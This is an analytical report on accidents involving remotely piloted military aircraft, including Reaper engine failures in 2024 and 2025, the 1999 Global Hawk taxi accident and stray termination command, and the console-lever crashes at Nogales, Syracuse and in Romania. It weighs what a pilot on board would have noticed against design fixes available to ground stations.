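Combat losses also complicate the record. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran between 28 February and early October 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*). Of these, 45 were Reapers (Army Recognition, 2026, *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War*), or about a quarter of the pre-war fleet, according to TechRadar's *Forty-five Reapers lost as Iran's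 defenses expose a costly weakness*.

The mishap figures exclude shoot-downs, so the Class A rate greatly understates how many Reapers the Air Force loses in wartime. But shoot-downs are weak evidence about oversight, because commanders can send an uncrewed aircraft where they would hesitate to send a crew, and a pilot on board might not have survived the same missile.

### A propeller with no engine behind it, December 2024

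Individual investigations add details missing from these rates, such as how a remote crew responds when an aircraft fails slowly. On 16 December 2024, a Reaper was cruising over the Mediterranean, flown by a mission crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. At 17:00:18 GMT, its engine torque, the turning force that reaches the propeller, fell from normal to zero within one second. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) describes the nearly 23 minutes that followed.

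Five seconds after the failure, the pilot's display showed a warning that the electronic engine controller was unhealthy and had switched to its backup mode. The pilot pushed the throttle to full power at 17:00:46, but the torque did not return. As the aircraft slowed and began to sink, the crew declared an emergency, turned towards the airport and chose a place to come down away from people and property.

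No suitable airfield was within gliding range, so the crew used the descent to test possible explanations. They ran the checklists for a failed engine controller and a false torque reading, and scanned the aircraft for structural damage. They also swapped consoles in case the fault lay in the pilot's. Switching consoles had led to the crash near Nogales in 2006, but it did no harm here.

At 17:16 a sensor detected metal in the engine oil. The crew decided not to attempt a restart, shut the engine down and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. The operations supervisor and an Air Force liaison officer directed them to ditch. The data link ended at 17:23:02, with the aircraft close to the water. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force put the loss at $13.2 million.

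The investigators concluded that a toothed coupling between the engine and the propeller had failed. They based this on two engine-speed readings that differed although both were accurate, which is possible only if the propeller has become disconnected from the engine. The propeller stayed on the aircraft but no longer received power, so the magazine's headline was wrong that it had fallen off.

A pilot on board might have realized sooner that the propeller had disconnected. The engine sped up as it lost its load, and Williams listed engine noise and vibration among the cues a remote pilot lacks. But an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome, because no pilot could have reconnected the propeller in flight and the aircraft would still have been too far from an airfield. The board found that human factors played no part.

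Engineers had already tried to prevent this kind of failure. General Atomics, which builds the Reaper, thought the most likely cause was a retaining ring that had often worn out in the past. Honeywell, which makes the engine, had therefore begun replacing the ring every 3,000 hours instead of every 6,000, and suspected failures had declined for almost four years. Manufacturers also make changes after failures on crewed aircraft, as Airbus did after Flight 72. The shorter interval did not prevent this failure, which happened when the ring was only about halfway to its next replacement. Maintainers had also recorded a metal warning in this engine in July 2024, but their inspections found nothing further, and the aircraft flew 618 hours between August and December without another warning.

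### A chafed wire, August 2025

The second loss occurred on 31 August 2025, when another Reaper, flown by a crew at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, was returning to base after 19 hours in the air. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this accident, which the board's president signed in August 2026, attributes the loss to a wire fault inside the fuel control unit that no crew could see. The wire had probably rubbed against the unit's case until it sent a stray voltage to the fuel shutoff valve. The valve closed and cut off fuel to the engine.

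The regular pilot had just left for a toilet break, and the outgoing shift supervisor had taken the seat. All four attempts to restart the engine failed. The aircraft made the first automatically within seconds of the failure and the second almost six minutes later. A minute after that, the crew attempted a manual restart from the checklist, then made a fourth attempt that the checklist did not require.

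While the aircraft glided, the regular pilot returned and acted as a safety observer. The new shift supervisor sent another observer to help with communications and check the crew's work against the checklists. The supervisor also contacted outside agencies about recovering the aircraft. An observer took over the radio calls to air traffic control, leaving the crew free to handle the emergency.

A liaison officer asked the crew to land as gently as possible. They changed the landing site several times to find flatter ground and avoid populated areas, and lowered the landing gear. They lost the control link below 2,000 feet and disabled the command link, as their procedure required. The aircraft came down near the point they had chosen. The impact collapsed the landing gear, but nobody was hurt. The military removed sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site.

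The extra people in the room helped the crew share the work, but they could not restore the fuel supply. The descent also lasted long enough for colleagues to walk in and understand what was happening, which would have been impossible during the two-second dive on Qantas Flight 72.

Chances to catch the problem were missed on the ground before the flight. Honeywell had fitted the fuel control unit in April, and its standard inspection did not include removing the unit's top cover. Cases of the same wire chafing were already known. Maintainers installed the engine three days before the flight. Most military aircraft must have a check flight after an engine change, but the Reaper does not require one, and nobody told the crew about the new engine.

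A check flight might not have exposed the fault, because the engine ran normally for more than 18 hours before it stopped. The gap still matters for the moving hypothesis. If maintainers are to take over some of the work of a pilot on board, the Air Force needs checks at least as thorough as those for crewed aircraft, and in this case it required fewer. The board identified the chafed wire as the cause and listed inadequate planning or briefing and inadequate procedural guidance among the relevant human factors.

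### Errors that crews caught

These studies mostly leave out errors that crews corrected in time, which can greatly affect the statistics. The rate of human-caused accidents is roughly the rate at which people make dangerous errors multiplied by the fraction that nobody catches. If that fraction rises from 2% to 4%, the accident rate doubles, just as it would if people made twice as many errors. Readers cannot tell from accident counts alone which change occurred, but only a rise in the uncaught fraction would mean that oversight had become weaker.

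Tvaryanas and Thompson partly addressed this problem by including safety incidents as well as mishaps, and Taranto by including less damaging accidents. Neither study had data comparable to what trained observers collect on normal airline flights.

The best evidence of remote crews catching problems comes from accounts Hobbs gathered at NASA, such as those of the out-of-date lost-link procedure and the stuck throttle. They show that a changeover or a number on a screen can partly make up for the senses that remote pilots lack. They cannot show how often this happens, because they depend on what pilots remember and choose to report.

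In some of the Predator mishaps that Nullmeyer and colleagues studied, a second person at the station noticed the problem, but the crew still lost or damaged the aircraft because nobody acted on the warning. In several mishaps, the pilot did not react to information from the sensor operator. In other mishaps, an instructor and a student were confused about which of them had control. Written procedures often did not specify who should do what while the crew was tracing a fault.

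## Global Hawk in 1999: a wrong taxi speed and a stray command to end the flight

A Global Hawk crew uses a computer mouse instead of the stick and throttle that Predator and Reaper pilots have. Two onboard computers, running conventional automation, fly the aircraft according to a plan that people wrote weeks earlier. In 1999, while the type was still in flight testing, one Global Hawk dived into the California desert after picking up a command that staff at another base were testing. Another accelerated towards 155 knots (178 miles per hour) when it should have been taxiing.

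### Writing a flight in advance

The plan is a chain of waypoints, each with a position and instructions such as an altitude and a speed. According to an accident board quoted in Williams (2004), *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, "everything that the pilot and crew of a manned aircraft do" has to go into the aircraft beforehand. Negotiations over the mission, targets and routes could begin 270 days before the flight, and planners became actively involved 90 days before it. Once the targets were final, the planners needed three to five weeks to write and validate the plan. Validation was scheduled to take ten days, starting 18 days before take-off.

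The plan also had to include contingency routes for an early return if a flight went wrong, and taxi instructions for after the landing. The software made this planning slow. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the test programme, explains that the planning tools had to work with a general Air Force system that was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints. The contractors knew when they bid that the tools would need much more money before they could support sustained operations. The programme put off that spending because its purpose was to demonstrate that the aircraft was useful.

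In flight, the crew could change waypoints. The pilot could also order a landing, but only at a location already in the plan, according to the Air Force Center for Systems Engineering's *Global Hawk Systems Engineering Case Study*. Operators from the Air Force's test squadron learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets outside the plan. Merlin (2013), in *Crash Course*, notes that the Global Hawk's operator has no outside view, only a map with an icon for the aircraft.

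### The taxi accident

The error that damaged a Global Hawk on 6 December 1999 came from a reasonable rule in its planning software. In the 2006 study, Williams explains that when two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software assigned the leg between them 155 knots, which it used as the aircraft's descent speed. Its developers did not anticipate that two waypoints on a taxi route might differ by that much. Two of them did in this plan, so the software assigned a taxi speed of 155 knots.

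The wrong speed would have done no harm if the aircraft had never used that taxi route. But during the flight the avionics compartment developed a temperature problem, and the aircraft had to return early. Other traffic at Edwards Air Force Base then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan, whose taxi commands nobody had validated.

The aircraft landed normally and came to a full stop. When the crew then commanded it to taxi, it accelerated until it was going too fast for a turn and ran off the runway. Its nose gear collapsed, leaving its nose in the sand. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at about $5.3 million, including the sensors.

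The accounts differ in some details. Williams says the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, while the Air Force's statement and the RAND history place the accident at Edwards. The RAND history leaves out the descent-speed rule and says the plan had the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off. The two explanations are compatible, since Williams explains where the wrong taxi speed came from and the RAND history explains why nobody removed it. Williams called the cause a software bug in 2004, but wrote two years later that the software had performed as designed. The later description is more useful, because a programmer who checked the code against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

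### Who could have seen the number

The developers had the first chance to stop the error. A rule in the planning software or on the aircraft that rejected any taxi speed above, say, 30 knots would have caught it, but evidently neither had one.

The planners had the next chance, but they were short of time. Test staff were working on five or more mission plans at once, and members of the test squadron said afterwards that they had expected planning to break down. Hindsight may have shaped those recollections, but the accident report supports them. It listed the cumbersome planning process, the faster pace of flying and the shortage of trained staff as contributing factors.

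The crew had the last chance to catch the error before the aircraft moved, but they did not know the taxi speed was set to 155 knots. Williams recommended that control stations show the intended speed whenever a crew commands an aircraft to taxi. The Global Hawk's station also presented other information badly. Its status reports were in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use, and gave no trends.

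As the aircraft accelerated, the crew had no outside view from which to judge its speed. To intervene, they would have had to notice the speed on a display, realise that the aircraft was following its plan correctly, and stop it before the turn. Neither Williams nor the RAND history describes an attempt to stop it.

A pilot on board would almost certainly have prevented this accident, because pilots set their taxi speed by hand and would have felt the acceleration and seen the turn coming. But a Predator pilot, who has a throttle and a camera view, would probably have prevented it from the ground too. The accident is therefore better evidence against leaving the taxi to a stored plan than against having the pilot on the ground.

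After the accident, the Air Force changed its validation procedures and stopped test flights until March 2000. It also transferred responsibility for the tests from the manufacturer, Ryan, to its own test centre at Edwards. Some participants thought the centre would have worked more slowly and might have avoided the accident, although before the accident it had raised no safety concerns serious enough to justify the transfer.

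### The stray termination command

Eight months earlier, on 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk with no faults was at 41,000 feet, 20 minutes into a flight from Edwards, with an F-16 following it. Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the Global Hawk rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. The F-16 pilot could see that something was badly wrong but could not intervene.

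The Global Hawk was carrying out a flight termination command sent from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff were testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights there the following month. They did not know one was already in the air within range. The aircraft discharged its fuel from the wingtips and crashed without a fire in a restricted area, injuring nobody, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999). The Air Force lost a $45 million aircraft and the programme's only complete set of sensors.

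Norris, writing in Flight International, reported the programme manager's explanation of how the system worked. It used three radio tones:

- a constant monitoring tone, whose loss would make the aircraft return and land by itself;
- a tone that armed the termination system;
- a tone that kept the armed system from activating.

By this account, the aircraft briefly lost the protective signal as it banked, just as the command arrived from Nellis. According to the accident board, as reported by the Associated Press (1999), the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. Flight International later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards had been operating. These versions disagree about why the signal from Edwards was missing, but in each of them nothing blocked the command from Nellis.

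The mistake was possible because the Global Hawk flew so high. Signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a higher receiver picks up more distant transmitters. Over flat ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the receiver's height in metres. That gives roughly 160 kilometres for an aircraft at 5,000 feet and 460 for one at 41,000 feet. Norris put the transmitter more than 250 kilometres away. Air Force rules required staff to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, which made sense for low-flying aircraft but not for the Global Hawk. Edwards and Nellis were in different areas.

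People still had chances to prevent the crash. The flight repeated one the team had abandoned three days earlier, before a weekend. The incident report found that Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the new date. Some participants told RAND that Ryan had informed the right office, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave. An Air Force spokesman said no one was to blame. Either way, the flight's safety depended on a message between two offices, and the crew had no way of knowing it had not got through.

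### When a command to intervene causes the accident

An ordinary crewed aircraft has no receiver for a command to end the flight, so it makes little sense to ask whether a pilot on board would have caught the stray one. The Global Hawk needed a termination system because it had no pilot on board, and range staff had to be able to protect people on the ground if nobody could control the aircraft. The stray command activated that system and destroyed a healthy aircraft.

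The RAND history points out that nobody, on board or on the ground, could disregard the command. Designers could require the aircraft's own crew to confirm a termination, but the system must also work when the crew has lost its control link. Every added safeguard against a false command makes it a little more likely that a real one will fail. A stop command failed in 2019, when the Airspeeder, a prototype racing drone, flew out of control in England.

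Encryption avoids much of this conflict, because the receiver can reject a command from an unauthorised sender without waiting for anyone's approval. After the crash, the Air Force asked engineers to investigate encryption. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) records a second loss in November 2001, when an accidental destruct action ended the flight of an Army-owned target missile about 55 seconds after launch. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, cites both losses as reasons for developing an encrypted system. The new system replaced the tones with encrypted digital messages, and an aircraft first flew with the production equipment in July 2010, more than 11 years after the Global Hawk crash. The Global Hawk programme had modified its own termination arrangements much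 sooner.

Williams describes another case in which encryption would not have helped, because the command came from the aircraft's own crew. A Shadow, a small US Army surveillance aircraft, was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna did not receive it. The station's software kept the command active while it waited for an acknowledgement. The crew then took control of a second Shadow, which was approaching to land, and the station sent the command to that aircraft. Its engine stopped and it crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items before taking control, and no display clearly showed that the command was still active.

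### Later planning errors

More than two decades after the taxi accident, Army crews were still losing aircraft through mistakes made before take-off. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the Army's safety centre, gives several recent examples. One crew did not check that the ground control station had the digital terrain data, and its aircraft flew into the ground. Another loaded the lost-link settings incorrectly and left an antenna pointing the wrong way, and its aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. A third launched its aircraft in the wrong control mode, with a control surface set to push the nose down, and the aircraft pitched down immediately.

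A pilot on board might have seen the rising ground in daylight, though perhaps not at night or in cloud. The lost-link error could not have had the same effect, since a pilot on board doesn't need a link to fly home. The bad launch is the least certain case, because a pilot might have found the wrong setting while checking the controls but would have had very little time to correct it in the air.

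Koch reports that human error accounted for 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019–2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. The article does not separate planning and loading errors from other human errors, so the rise may have other causes. Equipment failures still caused most of the Army's mishaps with uncrewed aircraft. Koch recommends closer supervision, including spot checks by commanders. Software that prevented an aircraft from launching without terrain data would be more dependable, because it would check every flight.

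Changing a stored plan in flight carries its own risks. On 6 August 2021 a workstation froze while a crew was flying a Global Hawk near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, and the aircraft headed home on a stored route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, it did not descend as planned because the mission crew's pilot was late in cutting the workstation's link to it. Another pilot, working with an instructor, then had to correct the flight. This pilot sent a command overriding the altitude when the situation called for a new route, according to an abridged version of the board's report by CHIRP, a British aviation safety charity.

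The override left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high at the start of its final approach. Its stored landing logic began the approach anyway, and the aircraft overshot and crashed 6.8 miles north of the runway. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reported that neither the pilot nor the instructor had noticed the aircraft was too high. In clear weather, a pilot on board would have seen the runway far below.

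### Easy to correct, hard to recognise

When an aircraft follows a stored plan, people may make the most important decisions weeks before the flight. At that stage a planner can safely correct a taxi speed by typing a new number, and has time to ask a colleague, but the error is hard to notice. A speed of 155 knots was right for every descent in the plan and wrong only on the ground. To catch the error, a reviewer had to connect the number with the place where the aircraft would use it, among hundreds of waypoints and several contingency routes. Anyone could have seen that the speed was wrong once the aircraft was on the runway, but they would have had only moments to stop it.

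Williams suggested keeping pilots better informed of what the aircraft is about to do, or building automation that can respond sensibly to situations its designers did not foresee. The first depends on the pilot still paying attention after hours of uneventful flight. In 2006 Williams considered such automation to be at an early stage. Automatic checks of the plan are simpler, and they suit errors like the taxi speed, where a value breaks a rule that someone can write down.

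A missing airfield in a flight plan is harder for a reviewer to spot than an absurd number. In June 2018 a Global Hawk flying to the Middle East began to show signs of low oil almost 12 hours into the flight, and its engine stopped 26 minutes later. The pilot tried to reach Naval Station Rota in Spain, but the aircraft crashed into the sea. The oil had leaked from a cracked line. Investigators also found that the crews had not properly planned diversion airfields along the route, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash*. A pilot on board could have headed for any runway within reach, even one outside the plan. Planners would find the gap only by asking, for each stretch of the route, where the aircraft could land if its engine stopped there.

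## Controls and displays that misled the crew: Nogales, Syracuse and Romania

When a crew is flying by hand, a confusing console can turn a slip into a crash within minutes, whereas a mistake in a Global Hawk's stored plan could take weeks to cause harm. In three clear cases, the crew of a General Atomics Predator B, which the US Air Force calls the Reaper, cut off the fuel to a running engine. Crews did this by accident near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 and at Syracuse, New York, in 2020. In Romania in 2022, the crew did it on purpose but then tried to climb away because a display made it look as if the engine was still running. All three aircraft had conventional automation, consisting of an autopilot and a programmed lost-link procedure.

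### One lever with two jobs

The aircraft that crashed near Nogales on 25 April 2006 belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and General Atomics flew and maintained it under contract. The ground control station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. A General Atomics pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Either console could control the aircraft or the camera, so a pilot whose console failed could fly from the other.

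Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on the console's current job. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, describes the three positions:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
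| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which locked the camera's iris. If the pilot transferred control to that console without moving the lever, the same setting would stop the engine. A checklist required pilots to match the levers on the two consoles first.

This had already gone wrong once, in July 2004. The engine of a very similar aircraft, an Altair operated by the US Coast Guard, lost its fuel after a crew switched operating positions, but the crew restarted it.

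Pilots had to switch consoles because the consoles kept freezing. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) counts 16 of these "lockups" in the station's log from December 2005 onwards. Staff usually cleared them by turning the power off and on. On the evening before the crash, the pilot's console could not connect to the aircraft. A technician phoned General Atomics, whose support staff had not seen the problem before but suggested swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. The connection then worked, and the aircraft took off nearly two hours late. In its letter to CBP, the Board objected that such a swap may move an unresolved fault to the backup console.

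### Two minutes to find the fault

The accident pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. He took over at 03:00, for the second time that night. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, and when the picture came back, the data had frozen. The technician saw that the console had locked up and advised him to switch to the other console. The Border Patrol agent gave up the seat there and left. The pilot phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, for help. By the technician's account, the pilot was making this call when the technician repeated the advice.

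The pilot then transferred control without using the checklist because, he said later, he was in a hurry. He did confirm that the stability system was on and that the ignition was set to "hot", which are the first two items on the checklist printed in the National Transportation Safety Board brief. He seems to have remembered those but missed the critical third item, which is to match the fuel and propeller setting.

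Recorded data show what followed:

- At 03:32:57 control passed to the second console, whose lever was in the middle.
- At 03:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on a lower display.
- At 03:33:48 a speed warning appeared, and the nose pitched up and then down.
- At 03:34:11 the aircraft began a left turn.
- At 03:35:03 all data from the aircraft stopped.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. His main display was blank, because the console was still set up for a camera operator, who does not use flight instruments. The engine warning was on a crowded display, among several other highlighted messages that were not sorted by urgency. The station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the satellite connection had dropped.

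The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. The technician then switched off the ground data terminal, the radio equipment that carried the control link. The crew expected the aircraft to start its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route. This was a reasonable response to a frozen console, but the engine had stopped, so the aircraft could only glide, and without the link the crew could not restart the engine. The National Transportation Safety Board judged that the pilot should have been able to restart it if he had recognised the failure quickly.

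The backup systems also depended on the engine. To save its battery, the aircraft shut down the satellite connection, which was the other route for commands, and the transponder, which sent air traffic controllers its identity and height. Its automatic ignition worked only while the satellite equipment was on. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues call this a single-point failure because losing the engine also disabled a system meant to restart it. Ignition alone would not have restarted the engine, because the aircraft could not reopen its own fuel valve.

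Shortly after the technician switched off the terminal, the instructor arrived, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft had sunk below the line of sight of the ground antennas, and the instructor could not regain contact from the control station or a mobile one nearby. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house, without hurting anyone. The pilot had been unable to tell controllers where it was, and neither he nor they had declared an emergency.

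### What a cockpit would have supplied

A pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine run down within seconds of moving the controls. That timing would have given the pilot a strong reason to undo the action. The first sign the Nogales pilot noticed was a loss of height, and by then he had a plausible but wrong explanation. Standby instruments like those the Qantas captain used in 2008 would also have helped him tell a blank screen from a failing aircraft.

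A pilot on board would also have had more time. About 17 minutes passed between the fuel cut and the crash. The crew on the ground could command the aircraft for only the first two minutes, whereas a pilot in the cockpit could have reached the fuel lever throughout the descent.

Nogales therefore supports the weakening hypothesis more strongly than the Global Hawk's taxi accident does. The aircraft was flyable, but its pilot lacked a cue, and then a control, that an ordinary cockpit provides. However, only the two-console design made the original slip possible, and distance did not rule out a recovery, since the Coast Guard crew had restarted their engine in 2004. The instructor at Nogales found the fault by looking at the levers, without needing to hear or feel the aircraft.

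### Pilot, instructor or organisation

The NTSB gave the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. It also listed as factors the repeated, unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate supervision of the programme.

The instructor's absence mattered because the pilot was not fully qualified. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, he had not completed five required training events, including two on handover procedures, and no Predator B simulator was available. An Air Force representative normally approved pilots before CBP did. General Atomics asked CBP to add this pilot to its list without waiting for that approval, and a CBP trainee agreed verbally on the condition that an instructor was physically in the control station. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative rejected the pilot's application.

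The board addressed 17 of its 22 recommendations to CBP. It wanted a system that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns, give distinct warnings in order of urgency, keep the transponder working after an engine failure, and allow an engine restart without line of sight. It told CBP to find the cause of the lockups, have qualified engineers oversee maintenance, and list the equipment that must be working before a flight. It also called for better emergency training and for a backup pilot, or someone equally capable, to be readily available. Finally, it asked CBP to plan lost-link routes that posed less danger to people below, and to have its pilots meet controllers face to face to agree who would do what in an emergency.

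The other five recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Aviation Accident Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007), they included applying the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to uncrewed ones. The board also wanted every operator to report safety incidents and malfunctions within 30 days. Such a report on the 2004 Coast Guard shutdown could have given CBP warning before the Nogales crash.

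Carrigan and colleagues reanalysed the crash using HFACS and put more weight on the organisations involved. Their table lists 16 problems, only four of which are unsafe acts by people in the control station. The others include the lever's design, the lack of a simulator, and confusion over which government representative could approve a pilot. They argue that the NTSB focused on immediate causes and missed two broader ones, complacency and the lack of a proper reliability analysis.

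This criticism is fair of the probable cause but not of the letter the National Transportation Safety Board sent CBP. In the letter, the Board complained that CBP had not required a comprehensive safety assessment, and that CBP and General Atomics had accepted the lockups as routine. The two analyses found many of the same failings and differed mainly over which to treat as causes. The count of 16 does not settle that disagreement, because HFACS directs analysts to look for organisational failings and does not measure how much each one contributed. One of the four unsafe acts is also doubtful. Carrigan and colleagues blame the camera operator for leaving during the switch, but the flight manual called for the technician to take that seat.

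Johnson and Shea (2008), in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, charted the events of the same crash and the conditions that made them more likely. They traced the frozen console and the skipped checklist back to a habit of working around faults, and traced that habit to CBP's double role of operating the aircraft and doing most of the regulator's job. They thought an independent regulator might have acted sooner. The NTSB had similar concerns, and found that the CBP staff who oversaw General Atomics' maintenance lacked engineering and maintenance expertise.

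Johnson and Shea also suggest that operators tolerate workarounds because nobody is on board. They point out that most airlines would not recommend swapping a failed circuit board between working systems. If they are right, removing the pilot weakens oversight long before take-off, because engineers and managers are less cautious when no crew will be hurt. But they had no comparison group of crewed aircraft, and Lion Air's engineers took similar shortcuts on an airliner.

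To substitute for a pilot on board, the Nogales procedures provided for a checklist, a technician acting as co-pilot and an instructor in the room. Unlike a pilot's hearing, these safeguards worked only if somebody remembered to use them. All three failed on the night of the accident because nobody opened the checklist, the technician did not take the second seat and the instructor was in another building.

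### The fuel lever at Syracuse

On 25 June 2020 a Reaper crashed shortly after taking off from Syracuse. Its pilot meant to move the flap lever but moved the fuel lever instead, which stopped the engine. The two levers were together on the console, with no guard and no distinct markings.

A pilot on board would have noticed at once that the engine had gone silent, but would have had very little height in which to restart it. The accident is therefore much better evidence about the design of the console than about whether remote crews need a pilot's senses. Designers of crewed aircraft learned during the Second World War that pilots confused the flap and landing gear controls, so they began giving the knobs different shapes.

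Crews made several related mistakes between the Nogales and Syracuse accidents. In one, later in 2006, a contractor at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada pressed the wrong switch while raising a Predator's landing gear and shut off the engine at about 500 feet. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, the pilot tried to glide the aircraft back, but it crashed just off the runway.

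In December 2012 another crew lost a Reaper over Nevada because the throttle did not do what its position suggested. According to the U.S. Air Force report, staff had converted the control station from Predator to Reaper operations but had set up the throttle wrongly. Once the pilot turned off the autopilot's altitude hold, every throttle position except fully forward commanded reverse thrust. The pilot thought the engine had a problem, turned back and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. Another pilot had not done the station's preflight checks properly, and the accident pilot had then skipped the checklists that should have caught the mistake. The investigators listed instrumentation and sensory feedback among the human factors.

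Something similar happened less than three years later, in November 2015. A Reaper on a surveillance mission lost its starter-generator and diverted to another launch crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this crew tried to take control without calibrating its station for a Reaper. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost height. Air Combat Command, which runs much of the Air Force's combat fleet, described the eventual crash as intentional.

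### Why the error survived fourteen years

The design change proposed after Nogales would not have prevented the crash at Syracuse. It would have stopped a pilot from transferring control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, but at Syracuse the pilot moved the wrong lever on the console that was already flying the aircraft. The NTSB had asked CBP to prevent all inadvertent engine shutdowns, which would have covered both kinds of error. In October 2007 the board still could not evaluate the proposed change because CBP and General Atomics had not given it the design details.

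The Air Force also had to learn the lesson from a civil investigation. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration, neither of which controls how the Air Force equips its stations. Air Force boards investigate one accident at a time, so each would find that a pilot had pressed the wrong switch or that a crew had set up its station wrongly. A designer who compared Creech in 2006, Nevada in 2012 and the diverted Reaper in 2015 could see that crews kept giving engine commands they did not intend.

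The consoles probably went unchanged mainly because investigators could truthfully blame most of these accidents on someone who had not followed a procedure, and the obvious remedy was to tell crews to follow it. This explanation also fits Taranto's finding that Predator and Reaper crews, who shared a type of control station, made similar errors. After Nogales, Carrigan and colleagues had argued that designers should expect operators to make mistakes, and had recommended a warning and a lockout for mismatched controls. The 2012 and 2015 accidents suggest that the Air Force's stations still lacked an effective lockout to stop crews taking control with the throttle set up for a different aircraft.

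The design may have stayed in use partly because crashes like these were rare. Crews flew Reapers for hundreds of thousands of hours a year and nearly always moved the right lever, so managers could regard each crash as an exception.

### A stopped engine that appeared to be running

The Romanian accident began with a real malfunction. After takeoff on 14 July 2022, the launch crew handed the Reaper to a mission crew, who soon had trouble with its control systems. The mission crew ran the appropriate checklists, decided to land as soon as possible, and gave the aircraft back to the launch crew. Air Combat Command did not disclose the location, but Moore-Carrillo (2023), in *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper*, used local news reports to place the crash on the outskirts of an air base at Câmpia Turzii.

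According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report for MQ-9A crash*, the launch crew then wrongly concluded that the engine had "stuck torque", a condition in which its turning force no longer follows the throttle. A pilot who cannot reduce the engine's power may have to shut the engine down and glide in, and this pilot decided that doing so was the only way to save the aircraft. Over the airfield, the pilot cut off the fuel and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow.

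The engine stopped, but earlier malfunctions had corrupted the readings, so it still appeared to be running on the display. The crew believed the display and tried to go around (abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt). Without thrust, the aircraft flew into the ground southeast of the airfield. The crash hurt nobody, but it destroyed the $14.6 million aircraft and caused minimal damage to civilian property.

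The investigation board blamed pilot error, citing poor basic airmanship and "channelized attention" (concentrating on one thing and neglecting others). The crew had good reason to doubt the display, since they had just shut the engine down themselves. But they already wrongly believed that the engine was not obeying its controls, which may have made it easier to accept the false reading as a sign that the shutdown had failed.

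A pilot on board would have heard the engine stop and felt the loss of thrust, whatever the display showed. The Reaper's propeller is at the back, so looking forward would not have helped. The pilot might also have corrected the first diagnosis by moving the throttle and listening for a response. Of the three accidents, the one in Romania gives the best evidence that a remote crew needs information from outside its normal displays, because the crew read a display that was wrong, whereas the Nogales crew missed a correct warning on a screen.

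The crew that lost a Reaper over the Mediterranean in December 2024 handled a doubtful reading better by testing it before they shut down the engine. But they had far more time, and no airfield was close enough for them to try a quick landing.

### Could better design have prevented them?

One could argue that these were ordinary design faults, which engineers could fix without putting anyone on board. That is convincing for Syracuse, where a guard over the fuel lever, or a knob that felt different, would have made the slip much less likely and cost very little.

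It is also largely convincing for Nogales. Designers could have given the fuel valve its own lever, or prevented the console from taking control until its levers matched. Johnson and Shea note that other systems already rearranged their displays automatically when a controller changed position. Doing the same here would have put engine data in front of the pilot. A distinct alarm for engine failure might have stopped the technician from blaming the satellite connection. Each remedy is easier to apply in a ground station than in a cockpit, because designers have more space and can add people and screens without adding weight to the aircraft.

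In the Romanian accident, another display would not have helped if it drew on the same faulty data. The crew needed an independent source, such as a microphone near the engine with its own electronics. Williams's simulator experiment with sound suggests that this could work. But the microphone's signal would still have to travel over the control link, and somebody would have to decide in advance that it was worth sending, whereas a pilot on board hears the engine anyway.

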